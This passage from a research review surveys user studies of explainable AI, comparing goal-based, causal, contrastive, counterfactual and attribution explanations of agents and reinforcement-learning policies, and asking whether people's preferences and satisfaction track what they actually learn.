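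Participants reported better understanding when a move came with either reason. The shortest-route reason also increased their trust, while the flexibility reason had almost no effect on it. Explaining only the critical moves, where the choice of direction mattered, lowered reported understanding but saved time. Explaining only those moves with both kinds of reason did not raise understanding, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, though people got through this version faster than through a plain list of every move. The statistical tests treated all 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21 of them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

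### Effects on what people did

Two studies measured how people acted when an agent explained its actions. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (2012), Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues had 16 people work with a software agent to find coloured blocks in a virtual building and deliver them in a set order. The person and the agent could not see each other, so they had to avoid searching the same room twice or fetching the same block. Each person played once with an agent that reported only its observations and actions, as in "I'm going to Room B3", and once with an agent that also gave its goal, as in "to search for an orange block".

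Teams took 596 seconds on average with the explanations and 593 seconds without them, but participants who received explanations agreed more strongly that they had a good idea of what the agent was doing (6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.1; p = 0.030). Their ratings of how well they understood the reasons for its behaviour barely changed, although the explanations added only the agent's goal.

The task may have been too easy for explanations to help, because people could usually infer the agent's goal from its actions. Several participants also correctly assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate. Harbers and colleagues suggest testing a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one, since people would then have something to learn from its explanations. With only 16 participants, the study could also have missed a modest time saving.

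The other study comes from Kaptein's thesis and lasted two and a half to three months. Forty-eight children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes used an app in which a virtual robot suggested activities, asked quiz questions and gave tips. The children rotated between three versions. One explained the robot's actions by what it wanted the child to learn, another put the same goal in emotional terms ("It would make me happy if you learn…"), and the third gave no explanation.

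The children followed suggested activities more often when the robot did not explain them. The explanations had no detectable effect on how long they continued with a quiz or how often they asked for another tip. This does not prove that the explanations reduced understanding, because a child who knows the purpose of an activity may reasonably decide to skip it. The explanations were also crude, because an activity often served many learning goals and the program picked one at random to mention. One possible reason the researchers considered for the result is that the explanations told children things they already knew.

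### Why attribution is an awkward comparison

None of these studies compared goal-based explanations with attribution or used a prediction test. Gyevnar and colleagues came closest to having an attribution group with the mechanistic explanations they collected, which cite events that influenced the car but do not score them.

The lack of prediction tests matters because the main theoretical argument for citing goals is about prediction. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that goals are robust causes. For example, someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed. A user who knows an agent's goal should therefore be able to predict what it will do when circumstances change. Researchers could test this with the coffee agent by removing all the staff cards, putting Ann back in her office and asking users where the agent will go. The goal suggests that it will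 still look for coffee, but users also need to know its preference to predict whether it will go to the office or the shop. The two-factor contrastive explanation includes neither the goal nor the preference.

Attribution is poorly suited to explaining planned action because it divides credit for an output among the inputs, and an agent's goals and preferences are usually in its program rather than its inputs. For the coffee agent, the inputs would be facts such as whether it has a card, whether it has money and whether Ann is in. An attribution explanation of why it fetched its card would give money a score of zero, because the agent does the same with or without money. That score is correct, but the explanation omits why money makes no difference, which is that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. No input represents that preference.

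Another difficulty is that attribution normally explains one output at a time, but the agent fetches a card to get coffee two steps later. Researchers could score each input's contribution to the whole plan, or treat the goals as inputs and measure the effect of changing them. Either would make the comparison fairer, but the second would put goals into the attribution explanation and so remove much of the difference the experiment was meant to test.

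## Causal and contrastive explanations of agents that learned by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards for some of the results, and learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The learned rule, called a policy, gives an action for every state the agent can meet. A policy is often a neural network, which has no goal-plan tree to read, so researchers have to build a separate model to explain it.

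### Following an action to its reward

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) presents such a model, called an action influence model. It is a graph of causes and effects in which each node stands for a fact about the world, such as the size of the agent's army. Each arrow means that one fact influences another when the agent takes a particular action. The chains of arrows end at the results that earn rewards.

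They tried it on an agent that chose among four actions in a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies.

| Action | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Number of supply depots |
| Build barracks | Number of barracks |
| Train marines | Size of the army, which also depends on the depots and barracks |
| Attack | Enemy units and buildings destroyed, which earn rewards |

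The researchers draw the arrows by hand. While the agent trains, regression models fitted to its recorded experience estimate each influence, for example how the number of workers affects the number of supply depots when the agent builds one.

To answer "Why did the agent build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. More depots allow a larger army, which can destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. If the chain is long, the program keeps only its beginning and end, so the user learns the immediate effect and the goal.

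Now suppose the user asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The program works in three steps:

1. It takes the current state, with 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units.
2. It calculates the state in which building barracks would be the best choice. That state has 3 supply depots and is otherwise the same.
3. It compares the chains for the two actions, keeps what differs, which is the number of depots, and adds the goal.

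The answer is that the agent built a depot to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. Winikoff's program would have left out the goal, since both actions serve it. This answer includes the goal but omits the figure of 3 depots and gives no information about barracks. A plain "why" question would get much the same answer, so the contrast affects which facts are selected more than what the user reads.

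Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four groups. All participants watched five clips of the game. One group received no explanation, while the other three could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each clip. Two of these three groups received causal explanations and saw the relevant part of the graph with each answer. One of the two had a more detailed graph that included smaller actions. The remaining group read only which relevant variable an action was likely to increase.

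Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1. The last column comes from a second analysis in which "I don't know" earned nothing.

| Explanation | Mean score (out of 16) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Causal, detailed graph | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 56% |
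| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The group given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than the groups given no explanations (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034). The group given the detailed graph did not score significantly higher than the group given no explanations. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned a score of 8, so people without explanations had learned little they could use.

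Participants also rated the simpler causal explanations as significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than those based on relevant variables. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly, although their test scores did. The explanations also had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

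The experiment is good evidence that causal explanations help people predict what a learned agent will do. It doesn't show that contrast helps, because participants chose their own mix of "why" and "why not" questions. It also had no attribution group. Part of the gain may have come from learning the game, because someone who knows that an army needs barracks can predict a sensible player's next move without knowing anything about this agent.

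The graph describes the game rather than the agent's policy, so its predictions fail if the agent plays badly. Madumal and colleagues checked this by using the model to predict the agent's actions. Its predictions were correct up to 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, because the model did not handle the robot's continuous movements well.

Another limitation is that somebody has to know the causal structure in advance to draw the graph by hand. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) developed a method that learns the arrows from recorded games, although experts still have to choose the variables, such as the number of each type of unit. Zhang and colleagues also object that tying arrows to actions produces trivial explanations in games with many kinds of unit. If a unit can only attack, viewers learn nothing from an arrow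 between attackers and the enemy's base that they could not see by watching. In an exploratory qualitative study, experts said the graphs were useful for inspecting high-level strategies, but the study did not include a prediction test.

### Pointing to a later action

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on the action influence model. Thirty people watched a StarCraft II agent and wrote 240 explanations of its behaviour. They often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, for example that the agent was building barracks so it could train soldiers. Hilton and colleagues call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

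The new explanations therefore name a later action, which a neural network predicts from the agent's recent moves. They also take their reasons from a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent's policy, because the earlier model explained why an action was good rather than why the agent chose it.

For example, a user might ask why the agent trained marines instead of building barracks. The earlier model's explanation would be that the agent trained marines to enlarge its army and so destroy more enemy units and buildings. The new model's explanation adds that the army is below its best size of 18 and that training marines will enable an attack.

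Ninety people tried three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation. In two, they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they worked with the agent to build a series of structures and had to choose the action that would help it most. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | With a later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
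| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Explanations that included a later action did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task. The plain causal explanations did worse than in the earlier experiment. They were significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and even there a second statistical test fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

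The large gain in the building task makes sense, because a partner who knows the agent's next step can prepare for it. But the new explanations gave more information about the order of steps and also took their reasons from a different source, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. The researchers again drew all the graphs by hand.

### Describing a whole policy by its differences from another

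The explanations so far each cover one action. A user who has to rely on an agent in many situations may want a description of its whole policy. Contrast could make that description shorter, because if the agent mostly behaves as the user expects, listing the exceptions should be enough.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this idea in a maze on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Participants first memorised the policy of a player called Alice. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if something blocks her way. They then used decision trees to predict where another agent would move. The trees came in two kinds:

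complete tree(position) = the agent's move

contrastive tree(position) = the agent's move if it differs from Alice's, and otherwise "same as Alice"

If the agent moves right in the leftmost five columns and otherwise copies Alice, the contrastive tree only has to check whether the agent is in those columns, while the complete tree also has to include Alice's rule. But if the agent always moves up, the complete tree is a single instruction, while the contrastive tree has to separate the half of the maze where Alice moves up from the half where she doesn't. A contrastive description is therefore shorter only when the two policies overlap conveniently.

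The researchers chose policies that produced every combination of small and large trees. Small trees had 4 or 5 end points, and large ones had 9 or 10. With the tree on screen, each participant answered four questions for each kind of tree, one per combination. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so Narayanan and colleagues treated response time as the main outcome.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, contrastive |
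|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster (p < 0.001) | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |

Complete trees did better on at least one of the two main measures whenever they were no larger than the contrastive tree. The contrastive tree had no significant advantage even when it was about half the size of the complete tree. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any row, but with about 50 people the study could have missed a difference of 8 or 10 points.

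Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions twice, so the results apply to people who are comfortable reading decision trees. Although the paper is about agents that learn, the researchers did not train any and instead generated the agents' policies from random rules. These policies may be harder to relate to Alice's than the policy of an agent pursuing a sensible goal. The researchers also expect very large complete trees to become hard to use, which would favour contrastive explanations.

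Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind added to the mental load. Participants remembered the policy, since 98% answered a question about it correctly halfway through. In about half of the contrastive questions, the tree led to "same as Alice" and they had to apply her policy, while in the rest it led straight to a move. Whether the tree referred them to Alice's policy had no significant effect (p = 0.60). If recall was the problem, the extra load may have come from having to remember the policy throughout rather than from applying it.

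The maze result is compatible with the benefits Madumal and colleagues found. StarCraft participants who asked "why not?" learned which consequences of an action mattered, while the comparison groups had little or no such information. In the maze, both trees described the same policy and neither gave a reason for any move. The contrastive tree only replaced some of the moves with a reference to a rule that participants had to supply themselves. Although contrastive in form, it explained nothing by Lipton's standard because it cited no causes.

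The tests also differed in that people in the StarCraft experiment had to apply what they had learned to new clips, while those in the maze experiment could look up each answer. If the maze tree had disappeared before the test, a short list of exceptions might have been easier to remember than a complete tree. The choice of reference could also matter, because Miller's foil is something the listener already expects, whereas participants had learned Alice's policy minutes earlier. They might have found it easier to follow a contrast with the way they would have crossed the maze themselves.

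### Showing both alternatives

A designer can avoid the cost of recall by putting both sides of the contrast on screen. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, did this for users who have to choose between two agents. Their program runs one agent and asks at every step what the other would do. When the two disagree, it lets each continue separately for a few steps and calculates

importance of the disagreement = |value of the state the first agent reaches − value of the state the second reaches|,

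where the value of a state is the sum of both agents' estimates. It then shows the five most important disagreements as video clips, with both agents visible. The comparison method, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a separate video for each agent from the moments when that agent's choice mattered most. Two good agents may do the same thing at those moments, so their videos can look alike.

In one experiment, 74 people watched pairs of agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and chose the better player. For all three pairs, people who saw where the agents disagreed chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw a separate video of each agent. Some participants who saw separate videos rejected the best agent because one clip made it look indecisive.

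In another experiment, 45 people judged which of two simulated drivers gave higher priority to things such as speed or distance from other cars. Participants did significantly better with Disagreements for one pair of drivers but not for the other. Amitai and Amir attribute much of this gain to the separate video for one driver, which happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Neither experiment found significant differences in confidence or satisfaction.

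Contrast helped when users had to compare two agents, a task it suits. In the maze task, users answered questions about one agent, and the second policy was used only to describe that agent.

The same approach can compare two actions by one agent. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, showed clips of where a simulated car went and where it would have gone if it had taken its second-best action. Other methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compare the agent's action with one that the user proposes. Amitai and colleagues compared their clips with reward decomposition, which displays how much reward of each type the agent expects from each action. For instance, the car may expect more reward for speed from overtaking and more for lane position from staying in its lane.

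Participants had to work out how the car ranked high speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. In two studies, people who saw both the clips and the expected rewards did better than people who saw either alone. The two may complement each other, because the clips show what would happen and the rewards show why that matters to the agent's choices, but the combined version also contained the most information.

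*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates counterfactual explanations. Each is an image of how the world would have had to look for the agent to take a different action, rather than of what that action would have led to. Seventy people watched a virtual robot fail to make coffee after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed something. The participants then chose the cause from 16 combinations of object and event.

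People who saw the generated images were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and ordinary snapshots. They took no longer and reported a lower mental load. They also trusted the robot more, which is a doubtful benefit because it had failed in every scenario.

The difference in accuracy is large, but the images nearly showed the answer. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained the robot in an environment that never changed, so an image of what it expected could reveal what was missing or out of place. A plain picture of the original environment might have worked as well, and comparison with a group that saw one would have shown how much the explanation itself contributed.

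### Comparisons with attribution

Other recent experiments have used prediction tests without an attribution group. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. Their predictions were significantly better with the new language-model explanations than with template explanations or none, and not significantly different from those of people who read explanations by human experts. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of how the tasks of agents in a team depended on each other. Users answered more prediction questions correctly with these explanations than with a baseline that described each agent separately and lacked some of the information in the new explanations.

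Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did include attribution, along with a group that received no explanation. Their 286 participants answered 14 questions about imaginary people, such as what somebody would probably do next. A virtual robot suggested an answer to each question and was wrong five times. The seven kinds of explanation included relevance scores for features, decision trees, similar past cases, and counterfactuals that gave the second most likely answer and what would have made it correct.

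Participants rated counterfactuals as significantly more explainable than no explanation, with average scores of 177 and 158 on a 30-item questionnaire. Attribution scored 167, and Silva and colleagues report no significant difference between it and counterfactuals. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, trust, speed or how often people followed the robot's advice.

With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences. It also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the researchers wrote the suggestions and explanations instead of using a trained agent.

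Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of attribution for agents that did learn by trial and error, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with different rewards. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it tried to die quickly. One hundred people saw explanations of single moments in the game and had to identify the agent's goal. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

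| Explanation | Goal identified |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People shown the saliency maps identified the agent's goal no better than by guessing, and for each of the four goals the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to die, for example, people most often thought it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map misleads people if the parts of the screen they think matter for a goal differ from those the neural network uses.

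This supports the view that attribution is a poor way to convey what an agent is trying to achieve. But none of the alternatives was contrastive, and none cited the agent's goal, since that was what people were asked to identify. The most successful alternative showed more of the agent's behaviour, from which people could infer the goal.

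## Which explanations people prefer, and whether preference tracks benefit

Miller expected lay users to find contrastive explanations more intuitive than complete ones, and many designers have since assumed that people naturally want contrastive, selective explanations. Researchers can test this by asking users to choose between explanations, but they need to test separately whether users also learn more from the ones they choose.

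### A ranking of six explanations

For *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Yongsu Ahn and colleagues surveyed 698 people in the United States in 2022. Each participant imagined receiving one decision from an AI system: a refused loan, a driving app's prediction of a late arrival, a good or bad medical diagnosis, or a good or bad film recommendation. Participants then ranked six explanations of the decision. The examples in the table are invented.

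| Explanation | Example for a refused loan | Causes given |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "We refused you because of your income, debts, missed payments and time in your job." | All |
| Counterfactual | "With an income of £31,000, you would have got the loan." | Few |
| Contrast with another person | "You missed two payments. An applicant who got the loan had missed none." | Few |
| Contrast with the past | "We gave you a loan last year, when you had missed no payments." | Few |
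| Similar case, short | "We also refused another applicant who had missed payments." | Few |
| Similar case, full | "We also refused an applicant with a similar income, debts, payment record and job." | All |

Participants ranked the explanations by how detailed, understandable, useful and trustworthy they were, and by overall preference. Complete explanations came first on all five measures, and the short comparison with a similar case came last. The full comparison with a similar case came second to last on trust and usefulness, so completeness alone did not make an explanation popular.

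Participants rated the complete explanation the most helpful for understanding the decision, even though they found it harder to pick out the important information in it than in four of the others. This counts against the premise that explanations help more when they are easier to process, but only to the extent that people can judge their own understanding, because Ahn and colleagues did not test what participants had learned.

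People's ranking of the explanations changed with the scenario. For the refused loan, they liked the counterfactual and the contrast with another applicant best. They rated a contrast about as highly as the complete explanation for the late arrival, where the contrast was with their usual journey, and for the bad diagnosis, where it was with another patient.

In 135 responses, participants justified their ranking by citing a particular factor that an explanation mentioned, such as income for the loan or browsing history for the films. They tended to like explanations that named the causes they already believed in. Selective explanations that chose causes by perceived relevance would please such users, but could leave their mistaken beliefs about the system uncorrected. Participants made fewer such comments about the medical diagnoses, probably because they had weaker beliefs about what should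 matter.

### Explanations that address a surprise

In *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about contrast. In their first experiment, 41 people played the director of a childcare centre and 42 played a phone company's sales representative. An AI predicted whether a child would get a priority place, or whether a customer would leave. Participants saw the details of each case and figures on how common each outcome was among people who shared those details. They guessed the outcome, then read the AI's prediction and two explanations side by side.

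In one case, the AI predicted a priority place for a child in average health who already had good childcare and whose parents had demanding jobs. A basic explanation for such a case lists the facts that led to the prediction. The other version started with the fact that children with good childcare are far more likely to go on the waiting list (54%) than to get priority (11%), and then gave the reasons this child was different.

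Maruf and colleagues wrote four kinds of addition to a basic explanation, depending on what a reader might have expected. The table shows how often participants preferred the version with the addition and how often they preferred the basic one. It omits cases in which they chose both or neither.

| What the addition addressed | Childcare: with addition / basic | Phone company: with addition / basic |
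|---|---|---|
| A particular other outcome seemed likelier | 33 / 13 | 23 / 6 |
| The predicted outcome seemed unlikely | 33 / 12 | 46 / 21 |
| Another outcome seemed likelier, because of a factor that had no effect | 38 / 14 | 34 / 31 |
| The outcome was expected, but a factor that seemed important had no effect | 8 / 6 | 14 / 20 |
| Total | 112 / 45 | 117 / 78 |

In both totals, participants chose the additions significantly more often. However, each participant made five or six choices and the statistical test treated them all as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the test result suggests.

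In the phone company task, people preferred the additions only when the AI's prediction differed from their own guess. In the childcare task, they preferred the additions in both cases. When the prediction contradicted their guess, they rated the version with additions 3.6 out of 5 for understanding the AI's reasoning, against 2.7 for the basic version. When the prediction matched their guess, the gap was smaller (3.6 against 3.2), and they also found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory information in the longer version.

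### What could reconcile the two studies

The most obvious difference between the studies is what their explanations contained. Maruf and colleagues added a contrast to the basic explanation, lengthening it from 29 words to 60. Ahn and colleagues included all the causes in the complete explanation and only a few in the contrastive ones. So in both studies, people tended to prefer the fuller explanation. They may like a contrast when it is added to the reasons for a decision but not when it replaces them. The theory, however, recommends contrast partly because it lets the explainer leave things out.

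Length alone cannot explain the preference. In the phone company task, adding a statement about a factor that had no effect also made the explanation longer, but no majority preferred the longer version when the outcome was expected. A better test would compare a complete explanation with two longer versions, one that adds a contrast and one that adds equally long text without a comparison.

Other evidence on length is mixed. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven qualities. Complexity appeared to be independent of the other ratings, which suggests that more detail does not necessarily make people less satisfied. But in an experiment described earlier, users preferred shorter explanations of meeting schedules.

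Surprise could explain some of the exceptions in Ahn and colleagues' results. A refused loan or an unusually late arrival may contradict what a person expected, and the expected outcome is then an obvious foil. Ahn and colleagues did not ask participants what they had expected, so their data cannot confirm this.

The exceptions also all involved bad news about something important. The two diagnoses allow a rough comparison, because they concern the same subject but only one is unwelcome. Ahn and colleagues highlight the contrast with another patient as matching the complete explanation only for the bad diagnosis. A bad film recommendation is also unwelcome but has few consequences, and they do not highlight it as an exception. This suggests that people value contrast most when an outcome is both unfavourable and serious. However, different people judged each scenario, and the explanations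 also differed in content.

People can prefer contrastive explanations even when they have not received bad news themselves. In Maruf and colleagues' first experiment, participants judged decisions about other people's children and customers, and generally preferred the contrastive versions.

### Differences between users

An average ranking can hide opposite preferences. Of the 77 people who commented on the comparisons in Ahn and colleagues' survey, 13 disliked all of them and, on average, ranked the complete explanation first. Another 14 disliked comparisons with other people and ranked the counterfactual first, followed by the contrast with their own past. But 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people, and 6 liked comparisons with people who had received the opposite outcome.

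These groups are small and consist of people who chose to mention the subject, but their comments point to a problem that the theory of contrast leaves out. Answering a valid contrastive question such as "Why me rather than her?" means comparing the user with somebody else. Some participants objected that everyone's circumstances are different, and others worried about profiling when an explanation mentioned demographic details.

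Personality might also affect which explanations help. Need for cognition is a psychological term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who score high on it might study an explanation that others would skip. Federico Cau and Davide Spano tested this with 288 people in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. Participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications without AI, with the AI's advice alone, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was right about five of the eight applications.

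Among people who received explanations, those with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking more, were not significantly more accurate than the others (p = 0.78) and did not find the task significantly easier (p = 0.47). Both groups said that the applicant's details mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then by the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano had expected people with a low need for cognition to rank the AI's output above the explanation.

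People in the experiment found counterfactuals less clear than feature-based explanations but made about equally good decisions with them. Compared with having no AI, the odds of a correct decision were about 48% higher with counterfactuals and 40% higher with feature-based explanations. Neither result met the study's strict threshold of p < 0.01, and direct comparisons between the designs showed no significant differences. Cau and Spano put more weight on the gain from counterfactuals than these results support.

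Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found an effect of personality in a narrower set of cases. They reanalyzed combined data from 242 people in the loan experiment and another on job applications, comparing attribution explanations of single predictions with explanations based on general rules or an overview of the model. They then looked at decisions in which the AI was wrong and reported low confidence.

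| Need for cognition | Copied the AI's error, general explanation | Copied the AI's error, attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 11% |
| High | 17% | 24% |

Attribution appeared to protect people who get less enjoyment from thinking but to mislead those who get more. Cau and Spano suggest that the second group engaged more deeply with the explanation and used it to rationalise the AI's mistake.

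This result needs replication before anyone designs for it. It rests on 133 decisions, and the difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.041). The reduction among people with a low need for cognition was not significant by itself (p = 0.10). The percentages also fit poorly with the published regression, whose coefficients imply copying rates of about 81% and 62% for that group in the job task, though the direction is the same. Cau and Spano left out the people who had seen counterfactuals, so the reanalysis cannot show whether need for cognition changes the effect of counterfactuals.

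Buçinca and colleagues found no significant effect of need for cognition on learning from contrastive explanations, although open-minded users seemed to learn more from them. Designers so far have little evidence for using a personality questionnaire to choose a style of explanation.

### Satisfaction with empty explanations

If ratings measure the quality of an explanation, people should give low ratings to one that tells them nothing. Psychologists call such an explanation placebic. Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people accepted an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

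Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which contained a usable reason. The 189 participants chose the age at which imaginary people should claim Social Security, the US public pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Claiming later raises the monthly payment but leaves fewer years in which to collect it.

Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each answer. One group received no explanation. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 produces the most money in the long run. The actionable explanation was that this person would live long and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments. All participants then took a test on ten new cases without explanations and earned a bonus for answers close to the best age.

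| Explanation in practice | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People who had read actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than those who had read placebic ones (p = 0.003). Compared with people who had no explanations, their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.07), but their bonuses were significantly larger (p = 0.04). The gain was modest, as even the best group's answers were off by an average of two and a half years of age.

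Participants in the two explanation groups were about equally satisfied with the AI. Using an equivalence test, Shymanski and colleagues showed that the groups' averages differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. Such a test can show that two averages are close, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. A designer who measured only satisfaction with the AI would have had no reason to choose the explanation that taught people something.

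Two other ratings correlated with performance. People who made smaller errors thought the practice had prepared them better (r = −0.39 between rating and error) and rated the explanations higher on explanatory power (r = −0.32). However, participants saw their error and bonus after each test answer and gave the ratings at the end, so those who had done well may have concluded that the practice and explanations were good. Neither rating differed significantly between the placebic and actionable groups, so the ratings were a better indicator of how well a person had performed than of which explanation that person had received.

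Neither explanation was contrastive, so the experiment tests reported satisfaction as a measure rather than contrastive design. It weakens any argument that uses reported satisfaction as evidence that a contrastive or selective explanation works.

### Asking for an explanation, liking it and benefiting from it

In their second experiment, Maruf and colleagues studied which explanations people ask for. They told 89 participants to imagine being a patient and gave them an AI's prediction of their risk of heart disease, with a basic explanation. Each participant received one of three goals for each patient: to understand the prediction, to change it or to keep it. Participants then chose at least three of six follow-up questions and rated how useful the answers were for the goal.

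The most popular question was which changes would lead to a different prediction. It ranked first when the goal was to understand or change the prediction, and second when the goal was to keep it. The answer was a counterfactual, such as that the risk would be low if the patient's total cholesterol were no longer high. Participants could also ask why they had not received a different prediction, and the answer was a contrastive explanation that gave the factor responsible for the difference.

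| Explanation | Popularity, to understand | Usefulness, to understand | Popularity, to change | Usefulness, to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Shown to all | 5.90 | Shown to all | 5.12 |
| What would lead to another prediction | 1st | 6.05 | 1st | 6.27 |
| Why not another prediction | 3rd | 5.81 | 4th | 5.68 |

For changing the prediction, participants rated the counterfactual significantly more useful out of seven than the basic explanation they already had. For understanding the prediction, the difference was not significant, even though the counterfactual answered the question people asked most often when trying to understand the AI. Each goal came with a different patient, so the patients' details may explain some of the variation between goals.

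Participants had to ask three questions, so their choices show how they ranked the questions but not how much they wanted to know. Once they were free to stop, they asked a fourth question in only 5% of cases. Maruf and colleagues could have measured how much participants wanted to know better by letting them ask no questions.

The argument from human conversation conflates whether people ask for an explanation, whether they like it and whether it helps them. These often coincide in conversation, because a listener who gets an unhelpful answer can say so and ask again. Users can't do this when a program displays an explanation only once, so each property needs its own evidence. Researchers can measure demand by recording what users ask when asking is optional, and liking by having users compare explanations with similar content, but they can show usefulness only by testing users' performance.

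In experiments described earlier, people's preferences did not match how much the explanations helped them. People liked counterfactuals about the alcohol limit more than causal explanations but learned no more from them. Omeiza's "why not" captions got lower ratings than the "why" captions but led to better predictions of the car's next action.
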